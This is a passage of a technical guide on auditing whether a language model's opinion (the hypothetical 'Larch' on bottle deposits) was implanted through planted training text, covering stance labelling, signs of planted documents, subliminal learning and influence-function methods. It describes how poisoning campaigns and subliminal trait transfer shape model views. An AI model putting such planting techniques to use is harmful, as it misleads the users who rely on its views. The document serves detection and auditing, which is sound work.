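An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. An auditor can use embeddings to find paraphrases of a suspicious post, including versions that a developer's own model has rewritten. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes a common procedure for finding redundant documents, which is to split each one into 512-token chunks, average the chunks' embeddings and group documents with similar averages. Averaging would hide a short comment on a long page, so the auditor should keep the chunks separate. Embeddings also capture a text's topic better than the side it takes, so essays for and against deposits may end up in the same group.

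To separate documents by the side they take, the auditor can have a language model label each one. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, did this for 32 US Supreme Court cases. They searched five public corpora by keyword and found, for example, 206 documents in one corpus for a case on lethal injection. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5. People also rated 80 of the documents, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the model's.

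Repeating the analysis with a random fifth of the documents left out barely changed the results. This suggests that the results don't depend much on which documents happened to be in the sample, but it can't reveal a kind of document that the keywords always miss.

Labelling errors matter most when the two sides of a dispute are nearly balanced. Ceron and colleagues' classifier recognised 81% of left-leaning documents and 89% of right-leaning ones in one of their validation sets. If it assigned the rest to neither side, an evenly divided corpus would appear to be 48% left-leaning and 52% right-leaning.

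### How closely models follow their data

The study in which Ceron and colleagues found that models' stances match their training data covers six datasets used for three model families. Two language models classified each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with one of them breaking ties. The researchers then labelled documents for or against eight policies, such as expanded welfare, and calculated each dataset's stance on a policy as:

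*(documents in support − documents opposed) / (documents in support + documents opposed)*

The models' stances come from their answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice tools. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, across 72 combinations of wording and instructions.

| Dataset | Use | Left- or right-leaning documents | Left-leaning per right-leaning | Correlation with model's stances |
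|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 6.0% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, late pretraining | 4.9% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 4.5% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 6.2% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| SFT data | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.6% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO data | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.3% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The low figure for The Pile may be due to Pythia's many invalid answers. Xu and colleagues also found that models' positions on the court cases followed the corpora closely, but found no strong match with public opinion. Only two of their eight models had trained on exactly the corpus they searched, and they used public approximations of the training data for four others.

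These correlations show that models tend to lean furthest on the issues where their data leans furthest, but a model could still be more one-sided than its data. If a model leaned exactly twice as far as its data on every issue, the correlation would be 1.

### When the model is more one-sided than its data

Suppose the auditor tests Larch on whether schools should start an hour later. The corpus contains 10,000 relevant documents, of which 5,200 favour a later start and 4,800 oppose it. Larch favours a later start on 80% of test items. Chance variation can't explain the 28-point gap. The auditor could reasonably look for a group of documents with unusual influence, though a model's stance might not match the split in its documents for several ordinary reasons.

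Repetition can change the balance of opinion in training. If the developer's pipeline used each of 5,200 documents on the favoured side four times and each of the 4,800 others once, training would include 20,800 favourable readings out of 25,600, or 81%. The auditor can't work out the effect on the model by multiplication alone, because the value of repetition varies. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematical text could largely replace new text, while heavily repeated Wikipedia text could not.

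Models may also learn more from some kinds of document than from others. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that, when sources conflicted, models preferred information presented in the style of newspapers and scientific reports. If sleep researchers wrote most of the documents supporting later starts and forum users wrote most of those opposing them, Larch might lean towards the researchers' view even if nobody had planted it.

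The consistency of false text also matters. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, measured against all the errors that could have occurred. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the model showed no preference for the correct solution in the main experiments.

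The same 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a higher probability in 87% of comparisons with a single random error, because it had spread the remaining probability over many possible errors. An auditor who uses matched sentences could get an inflated score in the same way. If supporters of later starts all use one slogan and opponents phrase their case in dozens of ways, the model will tend to give the slogan a higher probability than any single opposing sentence.

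Training order can also leave a model without the opinion that its training data carries. Liu and colleagues found that a balanced second round of SFT cancelled the effect of even a purely Democratic first round. If the two rounds were the same size, three-quarters of the model's SFT examples were Democratic.

Post-training can exaggerate a small imbalance in the data. Liu and colleagues trained models on 11 mixtures of two groups' opinions, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions that the training had covered, the models' direct answers were generally more lopsided than the mixture. When the models reasoned before answering, their preferences stayed much closer to the mixture.

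The auditor can check some of these explanations by counting tokens instead of documents, by counting each document as many times as training used it, and by testing the base model. A close match between the corpus and the model would not clear Larch either. Removing 300 planted documents from the favoured side would change the corpus split only from 52% to 50.5%. Planting more text could have tilted both the corpus and the model.

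### A reference set of state media

A collection of what governments publish helps an auditor who suspects a government. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) released one in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, with 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages. They matched a database of state outlets to 1,183 web addresses and extracted every page from those sites that appears in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public corpora built from Common Crawl. Labels separate outlets under government control from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

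An auditor can search this collection for passages that also appear in a suspicious slice, much as researchers have done with scripted news from Chinese state media. A match identifies a possible origin for the wording, but finding no match means little because the collection leaves out private sites that a government might secretly run.

The collection also shows that state media made up only 0.19% of pages in the English crawls by 2025, but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2. An ordinary sample of the Uyghur web already contains a lot of government text, so finding some in a model's corpus is not evidence of a special campaign.

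Among state-media pages in the English crawls, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise, in 2024, mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers, which would raise the controlled outlets' share even if they published no more than before. The article count includes copies of the same articles from several crawls, and removing those copies would leave 58 million.

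### Signs that someone planted the text

A slice can be small because few people care about the subject. The five honest writers on wine pouches would have no reason to use the same server, repeat the same paragraph or publish on the same date. Planted documents are more likely to show some of the following signs, but each sign also has innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanations | A useful check |
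|---|---|---|
| Common origin, such as a shared owner, server or user account | One company owns many local newspapers; unrelated sites use the same hosting firm | Whether the sites conceal the connection |
| Copied wording on unrelated sites | News-agency copy, press releases, template letters from a campaign group, plagiarism | Whether the text names its source |
| A burst of documents in a short time | A vote, a new report or a scandal | Whether documents for the other side increased too |
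| Text that appears between two crawls of the same page | New comments, corrections, a redesign, software that now keeps text it used to drop | Whether the same text appeared on other, unrelated pages |

These signs are not independent. If a recycling charity sends a press release to 80 local newspapers, the resulting articles share an origin, repeat the same wording and appear in a burst. An auditor who counted these as three separate pieces of evidence would badly overstate the case that the opinion was implanted.

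The best protection against false alarms is to run the same checks on comparable documents. Suppose 60% of Larch's 300 pro-deposit documents share a long passage with an unrelated site. If 55% of documents in favour of kerbside collection do too, the overlap is only weak evidence that the pro-deposit documents were planted.

Dates need care because a crawl records when the crawler visited a page, not when someone wrote the text. An apparent burst of text carrying the opinion may come from a larger crawl, or from other publishers withdrawing from the crawl.

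Comments make a common origin harder to find, because one person can post text on hundreds of sites with different, uninvolved owners. Graf and colleagues studied this route. The auditor then needs the commenters' account details, which the training data usually lacks. Some corpora lack even web addresses, which is why Ceron and colleagues had to leave The Pile out of a check on news sources.

### Text that never mentions the subject

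All these searches assume that the responsible text has some visible connection with the opinion. That assumption fails in *subliminal learning*, where one model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a second model on the remaining output, and that model sometimes becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

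Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced subliminal learning by training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. The effect was much stronger when teacher and student started as the same model. In that case, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control model did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

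Reading the number lists would not help an auditor much. When Tang and colleagues randomised everything except how often each number appeared, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the 160-million-parameter models.

Liu and colleagues passed on political preferences too, using only a teacher's answers to common-sense, general-knowledge and school maths questions.

These experiments all used concentrated training on text that a model had produced, so they give no reason to think that a stranger could change Larch's view of deposits by posting numbers online. The practical risk is synthetic training data, especially if the developer generated it with an earlier version of Larch. A keyword search of that data might find nothing about bottles, so the auditor should also ask which models wrote it and measure those models' stance on deposits.

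## How to compute which documents influenced a stance

A search can find documents about bottle deposits, but it does not show whether Larch would answer differently if it had not been trained on them. An influence function estimates this from the finished model, without retraining. It doesn't compare wording, so it can in principle identify a document that shares no words with Larch's answer. Koh and Liang brought the method from statistics into deep learning in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

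### Reweighting one document

Training lowers a model's *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts text. The loss on a document is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, and the training loss *J* is the average over all *N* documents. The derivation needs two kinds of derivative:

- The *gradient* of a loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases.
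- The *Hessian*, *H*, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures curvature, meaning how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves.

Let *ℓ* be the loss on one training document and *g* its gradient. The *query* is the answer under investigation, with loss *Q* and gradient *q*. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the derivation in full. In outline:

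1. Give the document a little extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises *J(θ) + ε ℓ(θ)*, where *θ* stands for all the parameters. With *ε* = 0 this is the original training, and with *ε* = −1/*N* the document is gone.
2. At a minimum every slope is zero, so *∇J(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(θ) = 0*, where *∇* means "gradient of".
3. The best *θ* depends on *ε*. Differentiating step 2 with respect to *ε*, at *ε* = 0, gives *H (dθ/dε) + g = 0*, and therefore *dθ/dε = −H⁻¹g*.
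4. By the chain rule, the query loss changes at the rate *q · dθ/dε = −q · H⁻¹g*. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
5. Removing the document means *ε* = −1/*N*, so the query loss changes by about *(1/N) × q · H⁻¹g*.

The factor 1/*N* is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect the ranking. What remains is the influence score:

*score = q · H⁻¹g*

A positive score means that the document supports the answer, because removing it would raise the loss on the answer and so make the answer less likely. Some papers, like Koh and Liang's, keep the minus sign from step 4, which gives a supporting document a negative score. Grosse and colleagues also keep it but measure the answer's log-probability instead of its loss, which makes the score positive again. An auditor who combines software from different papers should test the sign on a document whose effect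 is obvious.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose Larch had only two parameters. The training loss has a curvature of 4 along the first and 1 along the second, with no interaction between them, so *H* = diag(4, 1). Multiplying by *H⁻¹* divides a vector's first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. The query is an answer in favour of deposits, with gradient (1, 2).

| | Planted document, gradient (0.2, 1.0) | Ordinary document, gradient (2.0, 0.1) |
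|---|---|---|
| Ignoring curvature | 0.2 + 2.0 = 2.2 | 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 |
| With curvature | 0.2/4 + 2.0/1 = 2.05 | 2.0/4 + 0.2/1 = 0.70 |

The two documents have equal influence scores before curvature is taken into account. The ordinary document pulls mainly on the first parameter, where the training loss curves sharply. Moving that parameter would worsen the model's predictions on many other documents, so one document can't shift it far. The planted document pulls on the second parameter, which affects the loss on the rest of the data less, so it can shift that parameter further.

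With 1,000 training documents, removing the planted one would raise the query loss by about 2.05/1,000, which lowers the probability of the answer by 0.2%. Influence scores for single documents usually predict changes this small.

### Contrast queries

A document can score highly on a pro-deposit answer because it taught Larch what a deposit scheme is, or how people answer questions about local councils. Such a document would raise the probability of an answer in favour of kerbside collection too. To isolate the stance, the auditor computes influence on both answers and subtracts:

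*contrast score = q · H⁻¹g − k · H⁻¹g = (q − k) · H⁻¹g*

Here *k* is the gradient of the loss on the kerbside answer. Suppose *k* is (1, −1) in the example. The first parameter affects both answers equally, so it cancels, and *q − k* is (0, 3). The planted document now scores 3.0 and the ordinary one 0.3, a ratio of ten to one instead of three to one.

Sindlinger and colleagues use the same subtraction on pairs of sentences that differ only in one point of grammar or one fact. They note that outside such tests, an investigator may not know which alternative is correct. This matters less for a contested opinion, because the auditor can name both sides without deciding which is right.

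The difference in log-probability between matched sentences is a good query because it changes smoothly with the model's parameters. The stance score doesn't work as a query because it counts answers, and a tiny change in the parameters usually flips none of them, so its gradient is almost always zero. The auditor can also use the full "lean" formula given earlier, averaged over many pairs of sentences, because the gradient of a sum or difference is the sum or difference of the gradients.

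The results then explain only Larch's preference between those sentences. An alternative called Concept Influence replaces the sentences with a direction in the model's activations.

### Repairing the formula for real models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that *H* has an inverse. Neither holds for a large language model. Developers stop training before the loss settles, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions and *H* has no inverse. In other directions, the loss can curve downwards.

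The usual fix is to replace *H* with the *Gauss-Newton Hessian*, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and to add a small constant *λ*, called the *damping*, to the curvature in every direction. Grosse and colleagues set *λ* to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. In the example the average is 2.5, so *λ* would be 0.25, and the scores on the original query would fall from 2.05 and 0.70 to 1.65 and 0.63. If *λ* were much larger than the real curvature, the two scores would be nearly tied again.

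The repaired formula estimates how the finished model would shift if the document had more weight, with a penalty for moving away from the model's current outputs and parameters. This is a local adjustment, and Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss larger changes in how a model organises what it learns. An auditor instead wants to know about a model that never saw the document, which could differ in those larger ways.

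### Approximating the curvature

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. The gradients are also a problem, because each has 7 billion entries and there is one for every document.

Compression deals with the gradients. Multiplying each one by a fixed random matrix gives a much shorter list, and dot products between the short lists stay close to the originals. For the Hessian there are several approximations:

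| Method | What it keeps | What it discards | Cost beyond one gradient per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity (GradSim) | The direction of each gradient | All curvature, and the gradient's length | None |
| TrackStar | Curvature estimated from compressed gradients, in blocks | Links between blocks, and the gradient's length | One pass over the gradients |
| K-FAC | Curvature within each layer, in simplified form | Links between layers, and some detail within them | One pass over a sample of the data |
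| EK-FAC | The same, with the amount of curvature measured again | Links between layers, and some detail within them | A second pass over the sample |

*GradSim*, as Sindlinger and colleagues use it, is the cosine of the angle between two compressed gradients. Unlike the plain product, it ignores the gradients' lengths. In the example, the planted document's gradient is about half as long as the ordinary one's, so the cosines are 0.96 for the planted document and 0.49 for the ordinary one, even without curvature. Scaling every gradient to the same length also stops a few documents with huge gradients from topping every list.

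It also has side effects. Sindlinger and colleagues think it explains why very short fragments, such as a place and a date, often ranked highly in their tests on facts. A planted one-line comment might rank higher for the same reason, but so would thousands of harmless ones. A cosine also can't predict how much the model would change if the document were removed from the training data.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed *TrackStar* to search a whole pretraining corpus. It processes each gradient in four steps:

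1. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the training software already tracks.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers.
3. Reduce the directions that are common among the training documents or among the queries.
4. Scale the result to length one.

The score is the dot product of a processed document and a processed query. Step 3 reduces matches that come only from the template of the test questions. If every query in an audit favours deposits, step 3 could also suppress the pro-deposit direction, because all the queries would share it. Fitting step 3 on queries about many topics, with both sides represented, should reduce that risk.

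*K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian more directly. It treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. Each layer's large matrix then splits into two small ones, one describing the inputs and the other the output gradients. Inverting the two small matrices is enough to apply the inverse of the large one. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, the large matrix would have about 4 quadrillion entries, while the small ones have 272 million in total.

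*EK-FAC* keeps the directions of curvature that K-FAC finds but remeasures the amount of curvature along each one, since the independence assumption can make those amounts inaccurate. For the same layer, it stores 336 million numbers, about five times the layer's parameter count. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the layers that process each token separately, which contain most of a transformer's parameters, and ignored influence that passes through attention.

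The re-measurement often changes little. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC and EK-FAC on 16 pairs of sentences for each kind of grammar, the two methods ranked documents almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. The choice of memory-saving technique mattered much more, as rankings made by compressing the document gradients correlated only 0.20 to 0.75 with those made by simplifying the query gradients. An audit should therefore record the memory-saving settings as well as the name of the method.

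### Following the whole training run

All the methods so far use only the finished model, so they ignore the order of its training documents. This matters for Larch, which was pretrained and then post-trained. The derivation assumes that the model's parameters are at a minimum for the pretraining data, but post-training may have moved them away from it. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* that, with the optimisers developers normally use, even a document's effect on a single update depends on earlier batches.

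*Unrolling* treats training as one long calculation and differentiates through every step. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and it can handle several stages of training. But in its basic form, it needs every intermediate version of the model.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) avoids this with a method called *SOURCE*. It divides the training run into segments, such as pretraining and post-training, and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. Six saved checkpoints were enough for the paper's experiments. When EK-FAC is used to estimate the curvature, the formula for each segment resembles an ordinary influence function. An auditor has more reason to use SOURCE when tracing an assistant's stance back to pretraining data than when testing the base model.

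Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly. They start from the query's gradient at the end of training and work backwards one update at a time, recording how much each document's weight contributed through that update. If they need an intermediate model that wasn't saved, they recreate it by repeating the training steps from the nearest earlier checkpoint, as *GUILD* (2026) explains.

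MAGIC predicts what would have happened to one particular model, with the same starting parameters and the same data order, so the developer must be able to repeat the run exactly. Training must also be *smooth*, meaning that small changes in how heavily documents are weighted lead to steady, predictable changes in the result. Standard training often isn't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found they could fix this by treating the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but then the method can't assess documents from those first steps.

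### What the calculation costs

One MAGIC query costs three to five times as much as training the model. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 costs $2.75 million, so one query would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million. Ilyas and Engstrom's largest experiment was on fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter model.

An auditor needs only one backward pass, instead of 40, for the average contrast over all 40 bottle questions. The average is a weighted sum of queries, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that one pass can handle any such sum.

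In the less compute-intensive methods, most of the compute goes to the document gradients. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing a gradient for every sequence in a pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself. They therefore computed each gradient once and used it for dozens of queries before discarding it. Any later query requires computing the gradients again.

Chang and colleagues instead store compressed gradients, which they did for all 365 million documents (about 160 billion tokens) used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per number, storing that many gradients takes about 48 terabytes, and the 3.87 billion documents in the Olmo 3 mix would take about 500 terabytes. This method suits an auditor who wants to screen many disputes, because each new query needs only its own gradient and a set of dot products.

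If scoring the whole corpus takes about as much compute as one training run, an auditor could instead use that compute to retrain the model without the slice they suspect. Retraining would test only that slice, whereas scoring might find one that nobody had noticed.

Most researchers score only a sample of the training documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes fitting EK-FAC on 100,000 documents and scoring 5 million. Even a random sample of that size would often miss a small campaign. If 300 documents were planted in the Olmo 3 mix, the chance of the sample including any of them would be about one in three.

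It makes more sense to score every candidate from the keyword and similarity searches, plus a random sample for comparison. Sindlinger and colleagues did something similar in their tests on facts, adding the sentences relevant to each fact to a fixed sample of 5 million. Their whole project, with models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, took 1,730 GPU-hours including failed runs, which a university could manage.

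In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) trained a small model to predict gradient similarity directly from text. In one test, it processed 10,000 documents in 126 seconds, while computing gradient similarity on a 1-billion-parameter model took 1,373 seconds. At those speeds, the same hardware would need about a year and a half to process the Olmo 3 mix with Influcoder, and about 17 years by computing gradient similarity. Influcoder also needed about four minutes of set-up, and it performs much worse on kinds of text it did not see in training. It would be most useful for a first pass, with a full influence method applied to the documents it ranks highest.

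### From documents to slices

The three hundred documents in Larch's slice may each have a tiny score, so the auditor needs a score for the slice as a whole. The standard approach is to add up the individual scores:

*change in query loss without the slice ≈ (1/N) × sum of the scores in the slice*

This works only with scores that keep the gradients' lengths, such as those from EK-FAC or MAGIC. A sum of cosines can rank slices of similar documents, but it doesn't estimate the effect of removing a slice.

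*TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding up individual documents' influence scores misses interactions between the documents. It proposes a "group influence" that adds up the documents' gradients before multiplying by the inverse Hessian. This saves computation but gives the same number as adding the individual scores, because matrix multiplication distributes over addition. A method has to use more than the first derivative to capture interactions.

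One interaction arises because removing documents changes the curvature. The training loss is an average over documents, so each one contributes some of the curvature. If few other documents discuss bottle deposits, the slice may supply most of the curvature in the direction that encodes the opinion. In the two-parameter example, suppose the slice supplies 0.8 of the total curvature of 1 along the second parameter. Removing the slice leaves 0.2, so the parameter moves five times as far as the sum predicts, assuming the curvature is otherwise constant.

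A sum can also fail because the model has already learned what the documents teach. Once Larch predicts the planted text well, that text has little loss left to reduce and its gradients shrink. Suppose, as an invented example, that *n* planted documents raise Larch's stance score by:

*22 × (1 − e^(−n/100)) points*

With 300 documents, the rise is 20.9 points. But the slope of the curve at that point is only 0.011 points per document, so adding up the 300 individual effects predicts a fall of 3.3 points if all the documents are removed. With 600 documents, the sum predicts a fall of 0.3 points, while the actual fall is 22.

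This is the redundancy problem described earlier, and exact derivatives don't solve it, because they too describe small changes around the full dataset. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data almost perfectly but did worse at 20%. A planted slice is far less than 1% of a corpus, but it could be most of the text on its question, so a slice with a low sum may still have caused the stance.

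TracIn, an older method, may help. It multiplies the gradients at many points during training and adds the results, so it includes the period when the model was still learning from the documents. It requires saved checkpoints, and its basic form ignores curvature.

Choosing a slice because its documents score highly causes the opposite error. Some will rank highly because of noise, which inflates the sum. To avoid this, the auditor can select documents using half the bottle questions and add up their scores on the other half. The auditor should also compare the total with totals for random groups of 300 documents about deposits, ideally of similar length.

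A document's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so Grosse and colleagues can split its influence score among them. For a long news page, this could show whether the influence comes from the article or from a comment underneath. The split is only approximate, since each token's contribution also depends on the text around it, and they found the signs of individual tokens' scores hard to interpret.

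### How concentrated the influence is

A total for the slice doesn't show how the rest of the influence is distributed. Broad evidence should spread it over many documents, while a small campaign might concentrate it in a few. One way to express this is the *effective number of documents*:

*effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)*

The weights are the documents' positive contrast scores. If 1,000 documents have equal weight and the others have none, the effective number of documents is 1,000. Economists use the same calculation to describe how many firms effectively share a market.

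Suppose 250 documents carry half the positive influence on Larch's stance and a million carry the rest, with equal weights inside each group. If the weights add up to 1, each of the 250 has a weight of 0.002 and each of the million has 0.0000005. The squared weights then add up to:

*250 × 0.002² + 1,000,000 × 0.0000005² = 0.001 + 0.00000025 ≈ 0.001*

The effective number is 1/0.001, or about 1,000. It is a summary of the whole distribution, so it should not be read as the size of the planted slice. Other distributions give very different results:

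| Distribution of positive influence | Effective number |
|---|---|
| A million documents share it equally | 1,000,000 |
| 250 documents carry a tenth, a million carry the rest | about 24,500 |
| 250 documents carry half, a million carry the rest | about 1,000 |
| One document carries a tenth, a million carry the rest | about 100 |

As the last row shows, a single outlier lowers the effective number more than a group of 250 documents does, even though the group has five times as much influence in total. The auditor should therefore look at the top documents before interpreting the number.

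This illustrates how to describe concentration, but it is not an established test for planted text. Grosse and colleagues used an equivalent ratio for a different purpose, to flag documents whose influence came almost entirely from a couple of tokens, with a cutoff equivalent to an effective number of 2.25 tokens. They did not know whether such documents were errors or real influences.

Their results also show that influence can be quite concentrated without any sign of planting. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences carried between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. For some queries on the 52-billion-parameter model, the highest scores followed a distribution with so many extreme values that its standard deviation was infinite. The sum of squares then depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of the largest scores, and the effective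 number may never converge as the sample grows.

Counting only positive scores also distorts the result. Many documents may make an answer slightly more or less likely almost at random, and their effects mostly cancel. Discarding the negative scores makes the positive ones look like real support. Grosse and colleagues suspect that this makes influence seem less concentrated than it is, and they know of no good correction.

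If the auditor scored every suspicious document but only a sample of the others, the calculation has to scale up the sampled documents. With a sample of 5 million documents from a corpus of 3.87 billion, each sampled document represents 774, so its weight and its squared weight both count 774 times.

The effective number is more useful when compared across stances. If it is 1,000 for Larch's stance on bottle deposits but around 50,000 for its stances on battery take-back and other equally obscure questions, the bottle documents are worth inspecting. If it is also near 1,000 for the other stances, Larch may have few documents to learn from on topics like these.

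The auditor can also treat all documents from one source as a single item. If one operator published the 250 documents and the other million come from independent sources, the operator has a weight of 0.5 and the effective number of sources is 1/0.5², or 4. If 250 unconnected people wrote them, the effective number stays at about 1,000.

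## How well influence scores find the responsible text

The effective number of documents, like every other summary of influence, is only as accurate as the scores it is calculated from. Nobody knows which documents produced Larch's preference for deposits, so an auditor can't check the scores on Larch, but researchers can check influence scores on models they have built for the purpose.

### Training with and without a property

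Sindlinger and colleagues picked a property a model could learn, such as a rule of grammar or a fact, and removed every sentence they could find that carried it. They trained two models from the same starting parameters, one on the full text and one on the filtered text. If only the model trained on the full text preferred the correct sentence in a matched pair, the removed sentences had probably taught it the difference. The researchers then ranked about 5 million training sentences by contrast score and counted how many of the top ten carried the property.

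The models used the 2019 GPT-2 architecture and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The table shows the best result from GradSim, TrackStar or K-FAC, and how BM25 compared.

| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Best precision in the top ten | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
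| Word order in "which" questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, public-domain corpus | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Lower |

Even 26% is far better than chance. If 100 of the 5 million sentences state a fact, ten sentences picked at random would include one of them about once in 5,000 tries. The scores are therefore useful for deciding what to read first, but much less useful for deciding which text is responsible, since most of the ten highest-scoring sentences would be false leads.

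BM25 did poorly on facts partly because of the contrast queries. Subtracting a search for "Paris is in Germany" from a search for "Paris is in France" leaves only the two country names to search for. BM25 did substantially better when Sindlinger and colleagues gave it just the correct sentence. An auditor should use contrast queries for influence scores and ordinary queries for keyword search.

K-FAC did best on all four kinds of grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. Each setting had only one training seed, so small differences between the methods may not be real.

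### What ranked highly instead

In the Wikipedia experiment, 66% of K-FAC's top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France. Only 19% mentioned both. A few expressed the right relation between other entities, such as Germany and its capital.

Some of these sentences may still have been responsible. For entities with fewer than 30,000 mentions, Sindlinger and colleagues also removed sentences that named only one of a fact's two entities, but they counted a top-ten sentence as a hit only if it named both. Their precision figures for facts therefore understate how often the methods found text that was missing from the filtered model's training data.

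The grammar results also included near misses. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself" because it also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun.

Removing the text also had a limited effect on which facts the model learned. The Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, and the filtered model failed on only 261 of those. It may have guessed the others from related text, or the filter may have missed some sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores only on the facts that the filtered model failed to learn, so the weak results come from cases where removing the text changed what the model learned.

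### Why opinions should be harder

A single sentence can state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and a researcher can find similar sentences by searching for the two names. Support for bottle deposits has no such marker, because writers can convey it by describing a clean beach, quoting a contented shopkeeper or complaining about the bin lorry. Ceron and colleagues found that models' stances matched the overall lean of their corpora, which also suggests that ordinary opinions draw on many documents.

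If methods that look for the source of a fact mostly return sentences that mention only half of it, methods that look for the source of Larch's stance will probably return plenty of text that mentions litter, refunds or councils without expressing the stance. Contrast queries should remove some of this text, but the fact experiments had the same problem even with contrast queries.

A planted opinion could be easier to trace than an ordinary one. The best result in the table was for a pattern that depends on a small, fixed set of words, and a campaign that repeats one slogan might leave a similarly clear signal. This is a guess, and it would not apply to a campaign that varied its wording.

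Influence scores also may not separate planted documents from sincere ones that favour the same side. They measure what a document contributed, and a sincere post can contribute as much as a paid one. Suppose the corpus contains Larch's 300 planted documents and 5,000 sincere ones that also favour deposits. A perfect method would rank all 5,300 above everything else. If the planted documents were no more influential than the sincere ones, only about 17 of the top 300 would be planted (300 × 300/5,300).

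### Earlier results on tracing facts

Keyword search is hard to beat at finding the source of a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts it did not know. BM25, a keyword search method, found the relevant training text better than TracIn or embedding search.

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale with the 8-billion-parameter model they used to develop TrackStar. For each of 5,415 facts, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for text that stated it. They also trained the model for one step on each retrieved sentence and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

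| Method | Facts with a stating sentence in the top ten | Average gain in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% | +0.41 points |
| Embedding search | 79% | +0.31 points |
| TrackStar | 50% | +0.90 points |
| TRAK, an older influence method | 0.1% | −0.02 points |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52 points |

The pattern was the same when the search covered the model's whole training corpus of 365 million passages. BM25 found a passage stating the fact for 85% of facts and TrackStar for 52%, but a step of training on TrackStar's passages had about two and a half times the effect of a step on BM25's.

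Small tests can overstate how well an influence method finds the responsible text. When Chang and colleagues had TRAK rank correct sentences against only 300 wrong ones per fact, it scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always ranks first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001.

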